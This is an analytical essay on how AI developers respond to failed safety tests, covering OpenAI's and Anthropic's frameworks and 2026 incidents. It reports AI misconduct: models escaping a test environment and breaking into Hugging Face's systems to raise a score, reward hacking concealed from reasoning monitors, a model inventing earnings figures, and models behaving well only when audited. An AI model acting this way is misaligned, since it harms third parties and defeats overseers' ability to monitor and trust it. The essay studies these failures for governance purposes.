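Strict rules can also discourage testing. Joel Davis, a former FDA compliance official, warned at an industry meeting that firms might drop tests the law did not require, for fear that inspectors would misread the results, as Pink Sheet reported in *QC Lab Data Must Be Kept and Investigations Documented*. The risk is probably greater in AI, where much testing is voluntary. A developer could reduce it by declaring before each run whether it is exploratory or a readiness test, and counting every readiness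 test.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A chemist can usually assume that a well-mixed sample has one true strength, and measures it with a method whose variability is known. AI tests are more like the biological tests that the Barr judgment treats separately, whose results vary so much that an average is often more informative than any single reading. A language model may answer the same question differently each time. Averaging many runs is therefore reasonable, as long as the developer chose the number of runs beforehand and reports the spread, and the average does not hide a rare but serious fault.

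A drug maker that rejects a batch loses only that batch and can make another from the same recipe. A faulty AI model is more like a faulty recipe, because every copy has the fault. The developer may have spent months and a great deal of money on the model, so it is more tempted to explain away a failed test. AI developers also face weaker laws. A drug maker that ignores a failed test breaks binding regulations, and a court can order a recall of its products, whereas AI developers still choose many of their own tests and thresholds.

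The most important difference is that a model, unlike a tablet, can change in response to a test. Developers can train it on whatever the test revealed, and it may then learn to pass while still having the fault.

### Training against the failed test

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, to write code with security flaws. Models trained this way also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. The researchers then tried to repair the models by training them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The retrained models did well on the standard questions, but they gave harmful answers again when the prompt resembled the original coding tasks, for instance by asking for the answer as a piece of Python text.

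In a related experiment, researchers mixed the flawed code with harmless conversation from the start. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was flawed code, GPT-4o gave bad answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but this rose to 25 per cent when it was told to answer in a code template. The setup was small and artificial, and the repairs did reduce bad behaviour overall. Still, a developer that retested only with the standard questions would have concluded that it had fixed the model.

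Training can also remove the signs that testers use to detect a fault. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example involving reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a good score without doing the task properly. In a small training run that put pressure on what the model wrote in its visible reasoning, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with it became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A test that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model mentioned its hacks about as often as before.

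Researchers who deliberately train models against safety tests have had to guard against this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), teams of AI agents trained models to do better on an audit covering ten kinds of bad behaviour. The researchers identified four further ways to raise the audit score without making a model safer, and added a check against each. One danger was that a model might recognise the audit and behave well only during it.

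A developer that has trained a model after a failed test should retest it with questions that weren't used in the training. These should include some quite unlike the failed questions and some that closely resemble the situation in which the fault first appeared. It also helps to explain the original fault, use that explanation to predict where else it should have appeared, and check there.

### When a threshold deserves to change

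Sometimes the investigation finds that the threshold was wrong. If the county's dispatchers misfile more urgent calls than the program does, the limit blocks a program that would make callers safer, and raising it would be sensible. But if the county raises the limit to 10 simply because the program made 9 errors, it is lowering its standard to fit the result. The new limit could be the same in both cases, so an outsider has to look at the county's reasons and procedure.

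Google's *Implementing SLOs* describes a method for this. An SLO, or service level objective, is a reliability target, such as answering 99.9 per cent of requests successfully. Engineers check whether a service met its target, then compare the result with separate evidence of whether customers are satisfied. If the service misses its target but customers are happy, Google suggests loosening the target. If it meets the target but customers are unhappy, Google suggests tightening it. If it misses the target and customers are unhappy, the target stays and the team works on the service or its monitoring. Engineers apply a proposed new target to past data to see which incidents it would have caught. They also record who wrote, reviewed and approved the target, the reasons for it and the date of the next review.

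Customer satisfaction is a poor guide where the harm is rare and severe, since customers may be perfectly content until the day their data leaks. Google also warns that unhappy users may stay only because they have no alternative. But the general idea of using evidence from outside the failed test carries over well. A change to a threshold after a fail is probably a legitimate correction if it meets these conditions:

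- The evidence for it does not come from the failed score. The dispatchers' error rate would qualify.
- The organisation can explain what was wrong with the old threshold, and the explanation would have been just as good if the system had passed.
- The new threshold applies to every comparable system, and staff have worked out which earlier systems it would have passed or failed.
- Somebody with no stake in the release approves it, and the record keeps the old threshold and the original fail.
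- The system takes a new test, on fresh cases, against the new threshold.

Nobody can observe what an organisation would have done if the test had passed, but its past decisions provide some evidence. If it has changed its thresholds only after failed tests, and only to make them easier to meet, its explanations deserve little trust.

### Automatic halts and error budgets

An organisation can avoid some of these arguments by agreeing in advance what to do when a test fails. Google uses error budgets to do this for software. An error budget is the share of requests to a service that may fail. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out a model policy for an invented online game. The game's target is 99.9 per cent, so if it receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, 1,000 of them may fail. If failures over the preceding four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes and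 releases, with a few exceptions, until the service is back within its target.

Suppose the game receives 250,000 requests a week, and that 150, 100, 600 and 200 of them fail in four successive weeks. The total of 1,050 exceeds the budget of 1,000, so releases stop. In the fifth week only 80 requests fail and the first week's 150 failures drop out of the calculation, so the total falls to 980 and releases can resume. If a single faulty release caused 550 of the failures, it used 55 per cent of the budget. The team must review any incident that uses more than 20 per cent and give at least one repair the highest priority.

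Top-priority repairs and security fixes can go ahead during the halt. The team must work on reliability if its own code was at fault, but it may keep developing new features if the cause was a company-wide network problem. The chief technology officer settles any disagreement. *Good housekeeping for error budgets* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) describes another exception, the "silver bullet", which lets product managers override the halt for a critical feature. They may use it only rarely, and each use counts as a failure that needs its own review.

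Hilton and colleagues regard a halt as a last resort. Developers often keep writing features they cannot release during a halt, and when it ends, all the changes are released together and break things. A halt can also come too late. In a worked example from Google Cloud, releases stop on day 20, after an attempted repair has failed, and by then undoing two weeks of daily changes is impractical.

The county could adopt a similar rule for its pilot. With 5,000 urgent calls in four weeks, a limit of 2 in 1,000 allows 10 misfiled calls, and the eleventh would trigger a halt. Google's halt stops new versions while the existing service keeps running, which makes sense because changes cause most of its outages. If the county did the same, the faulty version would go on misfiling calls, so the county would instead have to return to an earlier version that worked, or to human dispatchers.

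Error budgets also make sense only if some failures are acceptable. Google engineers writing for USENIX, a computing association, explain that such budgets suited simple web services but do not suit privacy breaches or lost data, for which the budget is zero. The budget is also zero for an AI model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. The decision to halt such a model has to depend on a test of what it can do, because waiting for failures would mean allowing the harm that the halt is meant to prevent.

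An automatic pause helps only if someone notices it. In 2021, a Google system that allocates computing capacity used wrong data and scheduled a cut that would leave a critical service with far less capacity than it was using. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it sent no alert, and the cut caused a significant outage when it took effect.

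## What frontier developers' rules say after a failed test

Frontier developers also decide in advance what to do after a bad result. They cannot let failures accumulate, as an error budget allows, so their safety frameworks rely on tests of what a model could do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes twelve policies that set conditions for halting development and deployment when a developer's protections are too weak. Two of the best-known policies now differ on halting. OpenAI's includes a rule to stop development once a model becomes dangerous enough, but in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause.

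### From test result to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Broadly, a model reaches High if it significantly worsens an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical one might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

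Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is much better at hacking than its predecessor. Staff test a version that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker may find a way round the refusals, and they give it the best tools available. They send the scores to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that affects how to read them. The group then finds that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that more evidence is needed. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group recommends the matching safeguards, unless OpenAI has already put them in place and assessed them. OpenAI describes clearing a model only when its automated scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, so a model that scored above one presumably needs closer study first.

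The framework has no separate finding for a model whose danger the group cannot rule out. OpenAI begins work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding, but the framework does not specify whether doubt alone is grounds for a halt. This gap mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. The company concluded on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that the model had reached it.

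If the hacking model has reached High, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work and the risk that remains. For example, a criminal might trick the model into helping, so the report could cite how often hired attackers got past the model's refusals. A banned user might open a new account, which calls for identity checks. The model might also attack something on its own, so the report could cite how reliably a monitoring program catches a model trained to misbehave.

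Staff choose a measure and a performance threshold for each safeguard, so the model's release depends on a second set of readiness tests. OpenAI used to rerun the dangerous-capability tests with the safeguards switched on, but it has abandoned that approach as flawed. A model that refuses every test question gets a low score whether those refusals are easy or hard to defeat.

The Safety Advisory Group then has three options. It can recommend deployment if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can ask for further evaluation of the safeguards. Or it can find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release, such as access for trusted customers only. OpenAI wants these proposals to be as targeted and undisruptive as possible. The options don't include abandoning the model, so after a bad finding the group mainly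 has to work out what would make release acceptable.

OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the advisory group's participation. It appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who settles disagreements among them. Under this procedure, only the board can overrule the chief executive, either by reversing a decision or by ordering a different course. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information.

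The procedure depends on the words "sufficiently minimize", which OpenAI does not quantify. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Two panels could read the same Safeguards Report and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking the rules. The procedure does at least require someone to write down which dangers they considered, which makes omissions easier to find later.

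### The rule for Critical models

Models rated High need safeguards against misuse before release and security controls during development. Models rated Critical also need safeguards against severe harm during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release them. In all three areas, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had specified none when it wrote the rule, so the first Critical model would trigger a halt unless OpenAI had done so by then.

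The stated condition for ending this halt is loose. OpenAI writes the standard itself, and the rule, read literally, lets the halt end once the standard exists on paper. Any further constraint has to come from a separate requirement that the safeguards sufficiently minimise risk during development. "Further development" is also vague. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the rule as a commitment to pause model development, but the phrase could mean all work on the model or only the training that makes it more capable. With Astra, OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its stricter security controls. A ban on all work would also have stopped safety testing, so some exceptions are sensible, but the framework does not list them.

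In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but Astra seems to have become Critical before the update. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later OpenAI still applied the 2025 version to Astra, and that version appears to remain in force.

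OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code. Announcing it in May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 and left it to its other policies.

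### Rules for training runs and incidents

OpenAI's newer rules apply earlier, while a model is still in training. They came after OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their test environment that July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Since August, OpenAI has required continuous monitoring of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) whenever the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

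Here doubt leads to a halt, whereas in the release procedure it leads to more study. The difference makes sense because an interrupted training run can usually resume. Under the earlier rule for choosing between release and abandonment, pausing would be right even if 19 alarms in 20 were false, as long as a real breach would do more than 19 times the harm of a needless interruption. Monitoring is a greater burden than pausing, since it uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

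OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have long relied on safety cases. OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

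This moves the burden of proof towards the developer, as Wasil and colleagues wanted. Under the Preparedness Framework, work generally continues until somebody finds that a model has crossed a threshold, whereas under the new guidelines missing documentation alone would be a reason to stop. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework that would codify them. It also doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as they are for a reactor, because each advance in capability brings behaviour nobody predicted.

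A related set of rules covers what OpenAI tells the public about incidents. The company published it on 16 September as OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports of six incidents. In one, a model searched public code for leaked passwords to data services and then invented earnings figures when it could not get the real ones. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain how the process works. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks:

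| Track | When OpenAI reports publicly |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally a complex case that involves other organisations | Later, with no fixed deadline |

OpenAI may publish a first notice before it has finished investigating, and employees who think the teams have wrongly withheld a case can take it to senior leadership. The deadlines are useful because a company could otherwise delay disclosure indefinitely while it looked for a complete explanation. However, the most serious cases are likely to end up on the track without a deadline, and legal or security obligations can delay any report. The process governs only disclosure, so a team could meet every deadline while the training run that produced the incident continued, unless the monitoring rules or somebody's judgement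 stopped it.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had grouped these measures by stage: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misbehaviour after release. A bad result can therefore stop a model at several stages, though OpenAI decides each time whether it does.

### Anthropic's pause commitment and what replaced it

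Anthropic built its first policy on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more. If a model was about to reach a capability level whose safeguards Anthropic could not provide, the company would pause development and deployment.

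The policy seems to have worked for ASL-3. Anthropic credits it with pushing staff to develop filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons, and the company switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Meeting the higher levels looked much harder. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, an American research institute, judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A company that had promised to reach that standard or stop might have to stop indefinitely.

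Anthropic also said it changed course because its test results were often too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, and because American politics had turned against regulation. The company could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply, but it rejected this option because loose definitions would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

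Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, instead separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's analysis describes the main changes:

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot keep risk acceptable | Implied pause in development and deployment | No implied pause |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | At least ASL-3 safeguards, whatever rivals do |
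| Protection of models against theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment at higher levels | A recommendation to the industry |
| A model that could automate much AI research | A written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Work towards published safety goals; a "strong argument" for safety is a recommendation to the industry |
| Future safeguards | Start high, and lower them if rivals do less | Start lower, and raise them if rivals do more or Anthropic has a clear lead |

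Anthropic may now go ahead with a model even when its safeguards fall short of what it recommends for the industry, but it has to explain any gap between its practice and its recommendations in a Risk Report. It publishes these reports every three to six months, and they also cover what its models can do, how they could cause harm, which protections are in place and how much risk remains. When a decision needs the board's approval because it relies on the risk from rivals' models, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, must approve the report too. An outside reviewer must examine the report if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has redacted a significant part of the text.

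Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals on which it publicly grades its own progress. One goal is to develop automated attacks on its own systems that find more flaws than hundreds of human volunteers do.

Anthropic has kept revising the policy, which reached version 3.3 on 26 May 2026. According to its record of changes, version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company can still pause whenever it thinks appropriate, even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.2 let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, which reduces Anthropic's control over who checks its work. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and refined how the company updates its assessment of a single model between regular reports.

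Anthropic's earlier policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this means doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not just the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity is probably easier, since progress also depends on computing power.

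Anthropic explained the rewrite publicly and has kept the old versions online, as an honest correction of a threshold requires. Its complaint that such thresholds are ambiguous would have been just as valid if Opus 4.6 had scored far below this one. But the company had a stake in the outcome, and it removed the threshold just as its models were approaching it.

### Google DeepMind and the EU's code

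The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is closer to OpenAI's procedure. When a model reaches a "critical capability level", staff prepare a safety case, and general release goes ahead only if an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. For some dangerous abilities, the company also reviews safety cases before large-scale internal use. The framework does not commit Google to stop training a model, so its main sanction is to delay the model's use.

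Under a broader rule in the EU's voluntary code, a developer that signs the code may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks (large-scale risks to the public) are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, the developer must take whatever steps would make them acceptable before going on. These can include withholding the model, restricting it or withdrawing it from sale. The developer judges the risks by criteria it set beforehand, with a margin for error.

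On paper, the code's requirement is stricter than version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which a Risk Report could conclude that the risk from the industry as a whole is unacceptable while Anthropic carries on. But the code concerns only the risks of the developer's own model, and a company could consistently judge those acceptable while judging the industry's unacceptable. According to GovAI, Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations, so rules outside the Responsible Scaling Policy could also oblige it to stop.

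### Does it help if one developer halts alone?

Anthropic's main argument for dropping the pause is that the level of danger depends on every frontier developer. If the most careful one stops, the others carry on, and the careful one loses its place at the frontier and its ability to do useful safety research. Economists call this a collective action problem, because everyone might be better off if all the developers slowed down, but each loses by slowing down alone.

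Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose a careful developer's models add 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, and three rivals add 3 points each, which makes 10 in total. If the careful developer halts, its own point disappears. But its customers and some of its staff move to the rivals, who also lose the benefit of its research, and their combined risk rises from 9 points to 11. The halt has made the world more dangerous by 1 point. Now suppose the halt also has some chance of persuading one rival to stop, which would remove 3 points. In general, halting alone reduces the total risk if

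r + p × s > d

where r is the developer's own share of the risk, p is the chance that others follow, s is the risk that disappears if they do, and d is the extra risk that comes from giving up its place. Here that means 1 + 3p > 2, so halting helps if there is more than a one in three chance that the rival follows.

Anthropic in effect claims that d is large and p is small. Its own account of the policy's successes only partly supports this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some companies built similar filters against biological weapons. This suggests that a careful company at the frontier makes its rivals safer, which supports a high d. It also suggests that rivals copy what Anthropic does, which supports a higher p. The evidence for a high p is weaker, because rivals give up much less by copying a filter than by copying a halt.

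Any developer can also regard itself as the careful one. If each of the four in the example believed that halting would give the lead to someone worse, none would halt and the risk would stay at 10 points. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is making this argument sincerely or for convenience, because the company continues either way.

Binding rules for everyone would remove the problem, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, considers sufficient regulation unlikely. GovAI's analysts, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, reply that Anthropic should campaign more actively for regulation if it believes nothing else can solve the problem, although they recognise that the political climate makes this hard. OpenAI has since reached a similar position. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, written on the company's behalf in September 2026, Lehane (2026) called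 for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, arguing that no company, industry or government could meet the challenge alone.

### Clauses that relax safeguards when rivals do

Several frameworks allowed for this problem early on. Anthropic's first policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help to prevent. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader. It let Anthropic loosen its restrictions if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act. The company's commitment to pause was therefore always conditional, though GovAI finds that many people thought it was binding and that the company did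 not correct them. In February 2025, Google DeepMind similarly warned that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's clause applies when another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, but it must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to show that they are.

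These conditions prevent OpenAI from weakening its safeguards secretly, and the last one stops it from becoming the least careful developer. But OpenAI could still weaken them a lot. If safeguards were scored out of ten, OpenAI might start at 8. If a rival then released a comparable model with safeguards at 2, the last condition would let OpenAI drop to 3. A third company with a similar clause could then cite either of them to justify weakening its own safeguards.

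How much harm this would do depends on the danger. Somebody who wants help with a cyberattack will use whichever capable model has the weakest protection, so a second poorly protected model may add little risk. But each model that might escape its developer's control adds a separate risk, however badly a rival's model behaves. The condition on overall risk should therefore be much harder to meet for loss of control than for cyberattacks, provided that OpenAI assesses the two separately.

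OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether any set of safeguards is sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework does not specifically require OpenAI to acknowledge this judgement publicly. OpenAI could therefore apply a lower standard in an ordinary release decision, and only someone who read the group's reasoning closely would notice.

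### GovAI's verdict on the dropped pause

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause attracts public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while a Risk Report that admits to a high risk and justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without adding the new reports.

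Much of the new system also depends on trusting Anthropic, which sets its own goals, judges whether it has met them and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest some modest promises that the company could have made regardless of what its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals or board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of capability.

GovAI's defence sets out three options that Anthropic had. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which it believed would make it fall behind. It could have kept the commitment and then used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that each model added little risk even when that was false. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. Williams and Freund prefer the third option because they think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise nobody will keep. They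 add that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, that it promised to try to match rivals' better ones if the cost is similar, and that the Risk Reports cover some models it uses only internally.

The defence is persuasive about the choices it considers, but those choices leave out a partial or temporary halt. A developer can hold back a release while research continues, stop only the training runs that lack adequate security, or delay one large run for a fixed time. Each of these weakens the company's position less than a full pause would. OpenAI halted part of its work in August 2026, and Anthropic delayed the training of its next model in November. Williams and Freund had discounted the loss of the pause commitment partly because they doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The delay suggests that their doubt was a little too strong, although a company that chooses how long to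 delay gives up far less than one that must wait until its safeguards are ready.

### What a visible halt can achieve

Williams and Freund also make the best case for halting alone. Any company can publish a warning, but few would give up weeks of progress and revenue over a danger they did not believe in, so a pause is a more credible signal that the developer thinks the danger is real. A government or rival that sees a leading developer stop might therefore act. In the formula above, a visible halt raises p.

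There is not much evidence yet on whether one developer's halt encourages others to act. OpenAI's halt in August came before its call for national regulation in September and Anthropic's delay in November, as one would expect if it did. But the Hugging Face break-in came before all three and probably put pressure on both companies anyway. Fried and Sabin quote Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, who did not think the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to responsibly scale at maximum speed". A developer that slows down is less likely to be doing so alone when a rival says this openly.

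When one developer delays a single training run, the direct effect on when dangerous AI capabilities arrive seems to be small. In December 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, which modelled Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks. The median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay.

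An estimate in days leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. The company intended to improve security and alignment, and a model that is harder to steal or less likely to misbehave is worth having even if it arrives in the same week. The median also barely reflects unlikely outcomes. If there were a 5 per cent chance that the delay led every other leading developer to wait six weeks too, postponing dangerous capabilities by the full 42 days, the average delay would rise by about 2 days, nearly doubling, but the median would hardly change.

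## How OpenAI and Anthropic responded to failed tests, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model needed them. The company could not rule out, as it had for earlier models, that Opus 4 would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. It went ahead with the release because it had already built the safeguards, and it said it might relax them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold for requiring them.

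Anthropic held back more in 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company gave it only to selected organisations that could use it to repair their systems. In June it released a safer version, and its head of product management said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The Next Web calls the June release a reversal, because Anthropic had withheld its most powerful model and called for an industry slowdown, then released the model anyway. That criticism is fair only if the two versions were about equally dangerous. The White House soon shut down the release, and Anthropic could not restore it until 1 July.

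### The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 had two separate causes. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in forced the company to pause its own model training. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The pauses overlapped and are easy to confuse, but Astra was not involved in the break-in.

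| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | What ended the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Use of its most capable models in research clusters, where they could run code or reach the internet | Break-in | A limited, more secure way to run code came back fairly quickly; other work resumed case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Break-in | Two weeks of work on isolation, monitoring and alignment |
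| Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements | "Cannot rule out" finding | Each piece of work could resume once it met the requirements |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Both | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, with new safety and security requirements in place |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Not stated | Still on hold on 1 September |

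The investigation of the break-in found that OpenAI had not monitored every training run or model that used tools. The company had concentrated on the internal use of its most capable models and the reinforcement learning of new ones, which it considered its riskiest work. OpenAI extended the monitoring, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and redesigned its networks so that breaking into one part would not by itself open a route to the internet. It also tested the safeguards on its released products retrospectively and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. If that is right, OpenAI already had adequate protection for customers' use of its models but had not applied it to its own research.

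OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first. This order matters in any partial halt, because a developer that stops all work equally also stops the research it needs to end the halt.

OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). This may be true of the safeguards, which were also a response to Astra's abilities, but it cannot be true of all the pauses, because by OpenAI's own account the first one came immediately after the break-in.

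### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI reached its uncertain finding about Astra on the night of 6 August and published it the next day. It continued training and testing that met the new security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the US government of the delay.

Over the next three and a half weeks, staff investigated whether Astra really was Critical. Astra scored 100 per cent on an existing test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers during training, so staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and also found two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended web browser and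 operating system, where it found more unknown flaws and built working attacks.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating. OpenAI handled the inconclusive result soundly, because its staff identified a reason to distrust the first score, ran a test without that weakness and also looked for a different kind of evidence. If the perfect score had come from memorised answers, they would probably have found out.

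In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after first announcing the uncertain finding. As planned, only the small group of testers could use its full hacking ability at first, with wider access to follow for people defending computer systems. OpenAI accepted more false alarms in order to have fewer misses, and it warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

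### The evidence that Astra was safe to release

OpenAI had to show that criminals could not easily use Astra for attacks and that the model would not start one itself.

The main evidence on misuse was a set of requests designed to trick a model into helping with attacks. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. This comparison may overstate Astra's improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, describes similar tests whose prompts were meant to defeat earlier models, so OpenAI expected those models to do badly. But half of those prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise familiar tricks.

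An attacker can also try more than once, so refusals could not be enough by themselves. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. This figure is only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent and the released product has other defences, including filters and stricter limits for users whom OpenAI considers risky.

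The test most relevant to the break-in examined whether a model would attack something outside its task. OpenAI gave each model some of the hardest problems from the evaluation that had led to the break-in, many of them perhaps impossible, and planted an easier target in the surrounding infrastructure. Attacking that target would yield the answer but break the limits of the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3 per cent of runs and failed honestly in the rest, which is what OpenAI wanted.

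A clean record of this kind is not conclusive. If OpenAI had run the test 300 times, a model that attacked in 1 per cent of runs would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of showing no attacks. The test also used only two planted targets and one kind of task. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on imitations of the test, though it did penalise cheating in general. On 9 September, six days after the release, it revised the system card to explain more fully that a model with no failures in such tests may still be unreliable elsewhere.

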